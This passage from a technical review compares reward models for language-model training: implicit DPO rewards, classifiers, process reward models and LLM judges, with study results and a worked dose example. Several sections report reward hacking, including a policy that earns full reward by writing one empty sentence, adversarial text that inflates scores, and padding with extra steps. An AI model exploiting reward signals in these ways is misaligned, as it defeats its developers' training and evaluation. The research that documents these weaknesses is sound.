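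In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) controlled for this by training both types on the same preference datasets, starting from the same three models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equal, with the classifier ahead in 52% of runs. On pairs from other datasets, the classifier was ahead more than 90% of the time. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. It was also less accurate when only the prompts or only the model that wrote the responses changed.

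They then tested how the difference affects training. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses, a reward signal labels the better and worse ones, and DPO runs again on the resulting pairs. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model initially won 5.9% of comparisons with GPT-4, and 10.1% after a first round of DPO. After two more rounds, the win rate was 13.9% with a classifier labelling the pairs and 11.1% with the implicit reward.

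### A matched test of wording and subject

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* investigates the cause using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The researchers trained each as both a classifier and an implicit reward model, using the same data and loss, and repeated every run with three random seeds. One set of runs used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and the other used 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of maths solutions. Both types reached more than 99.3% accuracy on their training data, so any difference on new data had to come from how they generalised.

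The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to reword the chat test responses with as little overlap as possible while keeping the meaning, or to translate them into French or Spanish. They checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found one that had changed the meaning. They also tested the effect of changing the subject by running the chat-trained models on maths and code, and the maths-trained models on chat and code. The table gives pairwise accuracy averaged over the six models.

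| Trained on | Tested on | Classifier | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | Chat in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | Chat in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | Maths (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Maths (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | Code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Maths | Maths (RewardMATH) | 97.1% | 97.2% |
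| Maths | Maths (RewardBench) | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Maths | Code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The classifier beat the implicit reward on paraphrased chat in every run. The gap was widest when both were trained on one set of maths solutions and tested on another. The classifier was still nearly perfect, while the implicit reward was close to chance. The researchers treat this as a change of wording because the subject is the same. They also attribute the gap on ordinary chat to wording, because new test responses express familiar kinds of content in different words.

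When the subject changed, the implicit reward was often as good or better. It did better on code and on one of the two maths sets, and the two types tied on the other. Neither type, when trained on maths, ranked chat responses better than chance. *RM-Bench*, where implicit rewards also did well, tests models on responses that differ from their training data in both subject and source, which may partly reconcile its results with these.

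The classifiers also separated responses more widely. On ordinary chat, the average gap between two responses was 1.01 standard deviations of the reward for the classifiers and 0.81 for the implicit reward. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that wider gaps make reinforcement learning easier.

### Why wording matters more to a log ratio

The paper explains the difference by working out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other, unseen response. To keep the mathematics manageable, it holds the hidden states fixed and trains only the last layer. For a classifier, the change is proportional to

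$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$$

where each *h* is the hidden state for a complete prompt and response. If the new response's hidden state is closer to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one, its reward rises. Hidden states largely encode meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response will usually benefit too, even if it shares no words with the original.

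An implicit reward depends on individual token probabilities, and raising the probability of one token takes probability away from others. The change in reward is a sum over every pairing of a position in the new response with a position in a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two hidden states by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. For the chosen response, the coefficient is

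$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[a = b] - p_b(a) - p_a(b) + \sum_v p_a(v)\,p_b(v)$$

Here *a* is the token in the new response, *b* is the token in the chosen response, and *p<sub>a</sub>* and *p<sub>b</sub>* are the policy's probabilities for the next token at those two positions. The first term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the chosen answer to the dose question says "give 7.5 ml", and the policy at the first word assigns a probability of 0.5 to "give", 0.4 to "administer" and 0.1 to a third word. The sum at the end of the formula is 0.42. If another response also uses "give" in the same context, *ρ* is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42, and this term raises its reward. If it uses "administer", *ρ* is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48, and the term lowers its reward. The reduction is largest for good synonyms, because they are likely in the same position.

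The researchers designed a small experiment to show this effect. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement in a few fixed phrasings, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both types of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly, including on new prompts. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly", the classifiers were still always right, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had pushed the paraphrases the wrong way.

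For responses one token long, the paper proves that training never changes the last-layer weights of tokens missing from the training responses, so the implicit reward of any two such tokens stays equal and its accuracy on them is exactly 50%. A classifier can still rank them if the hidden states separate good responses from bad. The proof assumes fixed hidden states, but experiments that trained all the parameters found the same pattern. Dependence on individual tokens may matter even more when developers use log ratios to score single tokens or steps. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes such scores as noisy and in need of more stable versions.

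### Whether the model must learn to generate

A rival explanation is that an implicit reward is harder to learn than a classifier. Raising the reward of a correct response means raising its probability, so the model seemingly has to learn to write correct responses, while a classifier only has to recognise them. Lin and colleagues mention this conjecture as a possible reason for the weakness they measured.

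*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* argues, with a proof and an experiment, that a model can learn to rank responses correctly by implicit reward without learning to generate correct ones. The proof shows that an implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin *δ* while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most exp(*δ*/*β*). With a margin of 0.5 and a *β* of 0.1, that factor is about 148. If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the trained policy can rank every pair correctly and still fail nearly seven million times for each success.

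The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking whether a proposed route is a Hamiltonian cycle is easy, but finding one can be hard. Each prompt described a random network of 10 points. The chosen response was a valid cycle, and the rejected response listed the points in an order that did not form one. The researchers trained a classifier and an implicit reward model from Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter language model, on 1,000 such pairs and tested them on 200 more.

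The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than the classifier's 98.0%. When the researchers asked the same policy to write a cycle for each network in the training and test sets, none of its answers were correct. They drew only one response per network, so the policy might have succeeded occasionally with more attempts, but it did not need to generate cycles reliably to recognise them. This result concerns only ranking accuracy, so a gap between generating and checking could still help explain why policies trained with DPO sometimes do worse than those trained with reinforcement learning.

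The researchers also tested two other differences between the types, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A classifier reads only the final hidden state, while a log ratio depends on the hidden states at every position, so they built a classifier that used the average over all positions. They also built an implicit reward with no reference model in its formula. Neither change removed the gap. The second result does not contradict the losses on *RM-Bench*, because the DPO models there were trained with a reference model and only the scoring left it out. The paper does not explain why implicit rewards sometimes do better on a new subject.

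## Scoring each step of a solution

Unlike a classifier or an implicit reward, which usually scores the whole response, a process reward model can show where a solution goes wrong. Suppose one gives the two answers to the dose question these scores:

| Step | Response A | Score | Response B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 15 = 180 mg | 0.80 | 12 × 15 = 180 mg | 0.95 |
| 2 | The dose is 7.5 ml | 0.65 | 180 ÷ 120 = 1.6 | 0.30 |
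| 3 | | | 1.6 × 5 = 8 ml | 0.60 |
| 4 | | | Advice on spacing and seeking help | 0.70 |

Software can use step scores before a response is finished. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a language model scored several candidate actions at each step of a task another model was carrying out. Increasing the number of candidates from one to nine raised the success rate from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a set of customer-service tasks, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In reinforcement learning, training can use step scores to reward or penalize individual steps instead of the whole response.

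The standard process reward model is a classifier with an output at the end of each step. It reads the question and the steps so far, and a sigmoid turns its output into a score between 0 and 1. Training moves that score towards the step's label, so the meaning of the score depends on what the label means.

### Correct so far, or likely to succeed

A step label can record either the step's correctness or its value, meaning the chance of reaching a correct final answer from that point. Pan and colleagues describe correctness as backward-looking and value as forward-looking, and warn that the two could be unrelated. The division step in Response B is wrong, so its correctness label is 0. But its value could be high, because a capable model continuing from there may correct the error and reach 7.5 ml. A step can also be correct but have a low value if it begins an approach that is unlikely to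 succeed.

Correctness becomes ambiguous after the first mistake. B's third step, 1.6 × 5 = 8, is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes each solution only by the position of its first wrong step.

Some researchers instead reward progress, which is the change in value from one step to the next. If a step raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, its reward is 0.4. A step that only repeats the question gets a reward of 0.

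### Where step labels come from

The oldest source of step labels is human marking. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* gives PRM800K as its main example. Lightman and colleagues released this dataset in 2023, and its labellers checked each step of model-written solutions. Such labels record correctness directly but are slow and expensive to collect. Later projects often use them as a benchmark or a starting set for cheaper methods.

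Repeated completion, also called Monte Carlo estimation, estimates value. As *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains, a language model receives the solution up to a given step and finishes it *N* times. Software counts the *M* completions that reach the known answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes two labels that can follow from this count:

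$$\text{soft label} = \frac{M}{N}, \qquad \text{hard label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } M = 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model generates eight continuations from B's faulty division, and two of them correct it. The step's soft label is 0.25, but its hard label is 1, the same as for a flawless step.

Both labels depend on the model that writes the completions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, point out that hard labels overestimate the expected outcome, because one lucky completion is enough, while soft labels can be too low on problems that the completing model rarely solves. Pan and colleagues add that labels are least accurate for early steps and that a completion may reach the right answer by an invalid route. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution with eight completions per step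 needs 80 completions. A binary search needs fewer because it checks the middle step first and then searches only the half that must contain the first error. In a 16-step solution with a wrong answer, that takes four checks. The labelling software then marks every step before the first error correct and every step after it incorrect.

A stronger language model can mark the steps instead. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to check each step of 860,000 responses. Like human marking, this method tries to judge whether each step is correct, but the process reward model may learn the marking model's mistakes.

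Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, score a step without writing any completions. They measure how much the step raises the log probability that a language model gives to the correct answer, and subtract the average rise for several wrong answers. If a step moves the probability of "7.5 ml" from 0.2 to 0.6 and that of the only wrong answer, "8 ml", from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is log 3 − log 0.5, or 1.79. On a sample of 10,000 solutions, this method took 84% less time than repeated completion and generated 98% fewer tokens. A process reward model trained on these labels scored 58.8 on PRMBench, a test of error detection, against 38.8 for one trained on completion labels. The rewards for opening steps were noisy, so a second version used repeated completion for the first step only. A model trained on its labels scored 60.7, and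 the labeling still took 70% less time than repeated completion.

### Step rewards from outcome labels

Yuan and colleagues showed that a model can produce step rewards after training only on whole solutions marked right or wrong. The condition is that the reward has the log-ratio form of an implicit reward. One version of their training moves σ(*r*) towards 1 for solutions with a correct final answer and towards 0 for the others. The reward after the first *t* tokens is then the running total

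$$q_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\leq t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\leq t})}$$

where *y*<sub>≤*t*</sub> stands for those tokens and the prompt is left out to save space. A step's reward is the amount by which its tokens change this total. Response B had a summed log ratio of 5 and a reward of 0.5 when *β* was 0.1. If its four steps contribute 1, −1, 2 and 3 to that sum, their rewards are 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

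Any sum can be cut into parts, so the question is whether the parts mean anything. Yuan and colleagues proved that the running total is a kind of average over the ways in which the reference model could finish the response:

$$q_t = \beta \log \, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, y_{\leq t} \right]$$

The proof starts from the fact that exp(*r*/*β*) is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the complete response. This ratio is a product of two factors, one for the tokens already written and one for the rest. The tokens already written are fixed, so only the factor for the rest varies between completions. Its average under the reference model is

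$$\sum_{y_{>t}} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{>t} \mid y_{\leq t})\, \frac{\pi(y_{>t} \mid y_{\leq t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{>t} \mid y_{\leq t})} \;=\; \sum_{y_{>t}} \pi(y_{>t} \mid y_{\leq t}) \;=\; 1$$

because the policy's probabilities for all possible completions add up to 1. Only the factor for the tokens already written remains, and *β* times its logarithm is *q*<sub>*t*</sub>.

The average is weighted towards the best completions. Suppose two completions are equally likely, one with a reward of 0 and the other 1. Their ordinary average reward is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.62 when *β* is 1 and 0.97 when *β* is 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used. For a fixed set of final rewards, *q*<sub>*t*</sub> always lies between the average, which corresponds to a soft label, and the maximum, which corresponds to a hard one.

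This average uses the model's own rewards, so the proof shows that the step rewards are consistent with the model's score for the whole response, but it doesn't show that either is accurate. If the model has learned to reward a warm tone, the step rewards will reflect that too.

Yuan and colleagues trained models on eight solutions to each of 33,000 maths problems and tested them by best-of-N on competition problems, with three policies and N up to 64. The version trained with the DPO loss reached an average accuracy of 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for their reproduction of Math-Shepherd, a method based on repeated completion. The version trained on single solutions marked right or wrong reached 48.4%, and Math-Shepherd needed 38.8 times as much computation. Adding step labels from repeated completion did not improve results, though the researchers caution that those labels were noisy. Leaving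 out the reference model at scoring time did not hurt performance, unlike on *RM-Bench*. The researchers suggest this is because their reference model had already gone through preference training.

PRIME, a method that Cui and colleagues published in 2025, brought the same log-ratio rewards into reinforcement learning.

### From step scores to one number

Best-of-N requires one score per response, so an aggregation rule must combine the step scores. The choice of rule can change which answer to the dose question is selected.

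| Rule | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.65 | 0.30 | A |
| Product | 0.52 | 0.12 | A |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.64 | A |
| Last step | 0.65 | 0.70 | B |

If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones are, then the product is the probability that the whole solution contains no error. The product penalises length, since ten steps at 0.90 multiply to 0.35, less than A's 0.52. The minimum has no such penalty because it uses only the weakest step's score. The last score is a poor choice for correctness labels. B's closing advice may well deserve 0.70, but that score doesn't measure whether the division two steps earlier is correct.

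If each score is instead the chance of reaching the right answer, the last score already accounts for every earlier step, and multiplying the scores would count the same risk several times. Solution B is finished and its answer is wrong, so an accurate model would score its last step near 0. In that case the 0.70 is an error in the model, and combining the scores with a different rule would hide the error without correcting it.

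*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) follows this logic, using the last score for the Skywork process reward models, which estimate the chance of success, and the minimum for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which looks for the first error. Gadetsky and colleagues, however, trained their model to detect errors and found that selecting answers by the last score worked slightly better than selecting them by the product.

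### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (2024) is the standard test of whether a process reward model can locate mistakes. It contains 3,400 solutions written by language models to maths problems ranging from school to olympiad level. The model being tested must identify the first wrong step in each solution or indicate that there is none. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes a common way to turn step scores into an answer by picking the first step that scores below 0.5. With the scores above, this method correctly picks B's division and finds no error in A.

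The result is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with an error and the accuracy on solutions without one. A model that never reports an error has 100% accuracy on sound solutions but 0% on faulty ones, so its F1 is 0. The model trained on judge verdicts in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* tended toward this pattern on the school problems, where it recognised 99.0% of the sound solutions but located only 44.0% of the errors, for an F1 of 60.9.

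The annotations in *ProcessBench* also show that 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers contained flawed reasoning on the easiest set of problems, rising to 18.8%, 32.2% and 51.8% on progressively harder sets. The solutions date from 2024, so the rates for current models may differ.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists F1 scores for many process reward models. The selection below shows how much the source of the labels can matter, although the models also differ in size and age.

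| Process reward model | Source of labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Repeated completion | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd | Repeated completion | 28.9 |
| Log-ratio model, 4B | 197,000 outcome labels | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | Human marking | 56.5 |
| SCAN, 4B | Repeated completion with noise removal | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Repeated completion and a stronger model | 78.3 |

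*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* compared label sources and also ranked human marking first, even with the least data, followed by judge verdicts and then repeated completion. This order is consistent with the two meanings of a label, because ProcessBench tests for correctness while repeated completion measures value. The log-ratio model also measures value, which helps explain why it chose good answers in Yuan and colleagues' experiments but locates errors poorly.

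Process reward models with very different F1 scores can be about equally good at picking an answer. Gadetsky and colleagues used ten process reward models to choose among eight solutions per problem. The RLHFlow model in the table reached 60.0% accuracy and the one trained on PRM800K reached 60.4%, although their F1 scores are 30 points apart. Perfect selection would have reached 69.1%. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends reporting step-level scores alongside outcome accuracy because the two measure different properties.

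### Style, logic and training

Tiwari and colleagues tested how process reward models respond to edited text and to optimisation. They first edited ProcessBench questions or solutions and recorded how much the reward changed on a 0 to 1 scale. Some edits changed only the style, while others broke the logic and should have lowered the reward sharply.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
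| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the steps shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style changes barely affected either model's scores, but the models missed different logical faults. Qwen usually detected a false assumption, but its scores hardly changed when the question was removed. Skywork was somewhat better at detecting the missing question but mostly missed the false assumption. The evidence on pairing a solution with an unrelated question is unclear. According to the paper's text, Skywork penalises this heavily and Qwen largely misses it, but the paper's averages are −0.20 for Skywork and −0.32 for Qwen.

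Tiwari and colleagues then used an optimiser to search for text that would raise the reward of flawed solutions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the reward on eight new solutions rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The 7-billion-parameter version's reward rose by at most 0.07, and Qwen's did not rise reliably. They credit the minimum rule for Qwen's resistance, because text that raises one step's score does not help if another step's score stays low.

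That resistance failed when a policy was trained against the model. The researchers used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, an American maths contest, using only the process reward. They report rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. With the small Skywork model as the reward, the policy learned to write elaborate but faulty solutions, and its accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only one sentence saying that it would work step by step. That sentence contains no error, so a reward model that checks only for errors gives it full marks.

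The researchers rephrased the Skywork policy's solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, to measure how much of its reward gain came from style. The average reward fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy averaged 0.25, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain. The remaining 57% does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy had barely changed. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had changed Skywork-7B's reward by only 0.02 on average. A reward model can therefore appear insensitive to style on a fixed test set even though a policy can still learn wording that raises its scores.

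Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. That seems too strong for Qwen, because its reward fell sharply when the numbers in the question changed. The study tested three reward models with one small policy on contest mathematics. The policy could solve almost none of the problems at the start, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger policy or easier problems might have produced a smaller gap between reward and accuracy.

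### Weaknesses that differ by model

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions, some with deliberately inserted errors. They changed each solution in ways that should not affect its correctness: adding steps that restate earlier ones, reordering independent steps, and adding expressions of confidence. They measured how much the correlation between score and correctness fell, and how often the score rose by more than 10%.

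| Model | Original correlation | Loss from added steps | Loss from reordering | Scores raised by added steps | Scores raised by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 22% | 33% |
| Skywork | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 12% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 48% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 39% | 15% |
| RLHFlow | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 2% | 1% |

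Reordering steps hurt Math-Shepherd and Skywork most, while adding steps hurt Qwen and DeepSeek most. RLHFlow looks robust only because its scores had little to do with correctness even before the changes. Confidence markers lowered no model's performance by more than 0.02. Tiwari and colleagues found stability when they changed the wording and order within steps, whereas Shihab and colleagues changed the number and sequence of the steps, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

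Shihab and colleagues explain the effect of added steps for scores that use the mean. If a solution has *k* steps with an average score of *r̄*, and someone adds *m* steps with an average of *r̄*<sub>new</sub>, the score changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r\big)$$

Response B's mean is 0.64. Adding two steps that restate the 180 mg and score 0.95 each would raise it to 0.74, above A's 0.73, without correcting the dose. Under the minimum rule, B would stay at 0.30 unless the added steps changed the scores of later steps. The study did not train a policy, so it shows which weaknesses exist but not whether a policy would learn to exploit them.

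*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026), a small experiment, suggests that accepting bad steps does more harm in training than rejecting good ones. It used tasks with strict permit-and-forbid rules, so that a program could check every step exactly. Policies hacked verifiers that leaned towards accepting bad steps, while verifiers that leaned towards rejecting good ones only weakened the training signal. A verifier's overall accuracy did not predict which of these would happen, but a direct measurement of its selection errors did. The main results come from one 4-billion-parameter model and one family of tasks.

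### Training without step labels

Two methods from 2026 train process reward models without any step labels. The one by Gadetsky and colleagues also needs no correct answers. They insert a plus sign after each step before the supposed first error and a minus sign after the error, then measure the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to those signs. If the scores in the dose example were the probabilities of a plus sign, the score for an error at B's second step would be 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67, the highest of any position. They place several marked solutions in one prompt, because language models judge more reliably when given several cases together, and train the process reward model to choose the error positions that make the whole set most probable.

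On ProcessBench, this raised the average F1 from 37, when the same language model scored each solution separately, to 48, still below the 56.5 of the model trained on human labels. In reinforcement learning, the unsupervised model was more robust than a matched one trained on human labels. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths policy, training against the supervised model collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. Training against the unsupervised model finished without visible reward hacking, and the policy reached 82.9% on a set of competition problems, compared with 80.1% for a policy trained on checked final answers. A general-purpose Qwen policy eventually hacked both models. The researchers do not fully know why their model is more robust.

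TIPS, a method from Fan and colleagues, uses outcome labels without the log ratio. A language model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, marks each step right or wrong, and then gives a verdict on the final answer. It gets a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of how it marked the steps. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token, so reasoning that tends to lead to correct verdicts, such as careful checking of steps, becomes more probable.

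TIPS raised the ProcessBench F1 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 60.3 to 85.2, using 3,200 solutions marked only as right or wrong. That beats every trained process reward model in the comparison, including one with 72 billion parameters, as well as GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3), but not OpenAI's older o1-mini (87.9). A log-ratio model trained on the same number of outcome labels reached only 26.7. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* had concluded that step annotations remain particularly important for ProcessBench, but the TIPS result is strong evidence that they are not essential.

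Fan and colleagues support the method with a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\geq\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

*Z* is the reasoning, *Y* the true step labels, *D* the true outcome and *R* what the model has encoded before it starts to reason. The terms on the right are the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning, the uncertainty that corresponds to the verdict's error rate *P*<sub>e</sub>, and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely before reasoning (1 bit), the verdict is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and 0.1 bits would remain. The reasoning must then carry at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. That information could be only whether the solution contains an error, so the bound does not guarantee that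 the model will locate the error. The evidence that models can do so comes from the ProcessBench results.

Most of the gain depended on the written reasoning. Training raised another Qwen3 model's F1 by 13.9 points when the model wrote out its reasoning, but by only 0.7 points when it gave labels alone. Two annotators checked that model's feedback on 60 solutions after training. It correctly located the first error in 47 of them and correctly explained the error in 38 of those 47.

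The method's results also depend on the starting model and the task. An older Qwen2.5 model's verdicts kept improving during training, but its step marks got worse after an early peak, apparently because it had learned to predict the outcome without checking each step. On tasks where models use tools, the accuracy of locating the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Models often fail these tasks by omitting something, which leaves no wrong step to find. Fan and colleagues tested TIPS on finding errors and choosing answers but did not train a policy using it as the reward, so its resistance to reward hacking is unknown.

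## Asking a language model to judge

Developers can change a generative judge's criteria by editing its instructions, whereas a classifier reward model applies the standard it learned from its training pairs. A judge's performance depends on how many responses it is given at once, whether it reasons before answering, how it was trained, and how software turns its text into a number.

### Format, reasoning and training

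A judge that is given one response at a time scores it, say from 1 to 10, and GRPO can use that score directly. A judge that is given a pair picks the better response or scores both, and a judge that is given a list ranks it. Scoring 20 responses one at a time takes 20 calls, while comparing every pair takes 190. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reduces the number of comparisons by first comparing each response with two others, then comparing the rest only with the leaders from that first round. On a set of command-line tasks with 20 attempts each, comparing every pair selected a successful attempt 67.4% of the time. Using nine leaders selected one 67.1% of the time, with about a quarter fewer comparisons. A single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time on average.

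*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the formats on RewardBench, using the best settings for each. GPT-4o was more accurate at picking the better of two responses (90.5%) than at scoring responses one at a time (88.0%). The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate at scoring them one at a time (79.3% against 74.2%). The researchers believe that comparing two responses in one prompt takes a more powerful model.

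The judge can give its verdict immediately or write out its reasoning first. In the same study, writing a brief explanation first raised Llama's accuracy at naming the winner from 58.9% to 68.9%, but lowered its accuracy with single scores from 72.2% to 69.6%. Models trained to reason at length may gain more. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs that test knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.8% and GPT-4o 59.8%, although the two models also differ in other ways.

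Developers can prompt a general-purpose model to judge or train a model for the task. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds on ten sets of preference pairs, using scores from 1 to 10. Selene-1, a trained judge with 70 billion parameters, averaged 78%, while three general-purpose models averaged 74% to 76%. Prometheus 2, a smaller trained judge, averaged 66% and could not follow instructions to answer with only a number or only "yes" or "no". The researchers conclude that trained judges do not surpass general-purpose models, though Selene-1's results suggest a small advantage. Prometheus 2's results show that training a model to judge can make it less flexible.

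### From text to a number

The simplest method is to read the score the judge writes. Suppose a judge gives response A in the dose example a 7 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1. It gives response B a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4. Taking the most likely score gives both responses a 7, so they tie. If software instead samples one score for each response, they tie 58% of the time, B wins 36% of the time and A wins 6% of the time.

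The expected score avoids both the tie and the randomness. Software reads the probability *P*(*s*) that the judge assigns to each possible score *s*, and computes the weighted average:

$$\text{expected score} = \sum_s s \, P(s)$$

This gives 7.1 for A and 7.4 for B. The judge's slight preference for B is now visible, but B still has the wrong dose. A judge that redid the division would find the error and might give B a 3, which would put A ahead under either method.

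Another option is to ask the judge whether the response is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. A third is to train a probe, a small model that predicts quality from the judge's hidden state, much as the output layer of a classifier reward model does.

Girrbach and colleagues show why stated scores are often inadequate. They had 12 judges score the chosen and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each, with random sampling. Even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time, and some did so only 40% to 50% of the time. Two of the strongest judges also gave rejected responses an average of between 7 and 8 out of 10, which left little room to score the chosen ones higher.

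Ties were common as a result. On a scale of 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it gave both responses the same score in more than 42%. A scale of 1 to 10 reduced ties to 27%.

The table gives the average accuracy on the ten sets of preference pairs, with ties in the stated scores broken at random.

| Judge | Stated score | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
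|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

The expected score helped three of the five judges but hurt Qwen3 14B, whose token probabilities predicted quality poorly. The probes worked for all three judges tested. The probability of "yes" tended to be close to 0 or 1, so it matched human and GPT-4 ratings of single responses less closely than the other scores did. The choice of method also matters for best-of-N. When Llama 3.3 70B scored 22 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, its expected scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with GPT-5-mini's ranking, compared with 0.30 for its stated scores.

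Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the expected score beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges. The most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B. The expected score picked the right response in about 70% of those ties, so the probabilities contained information that the most likely scores left out. Widening the scale from 9 points to 99 lowered Llama's tie rate to 24% but raised GPT-4o's to 20%. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that the best range varies with the judge and the dataset.

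Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before scoring can make the expected score less useful. After writing an explanation, a judge tends to put nearly all the probability on the score that fits it. When GPT-4o scored single RewardBench responses, the standard deviation of the score was 0.103 of the scale without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Dropping the explanation raised Llama's accuracy by 6.6 points with the expected score and 2.6 points with the most likely score.

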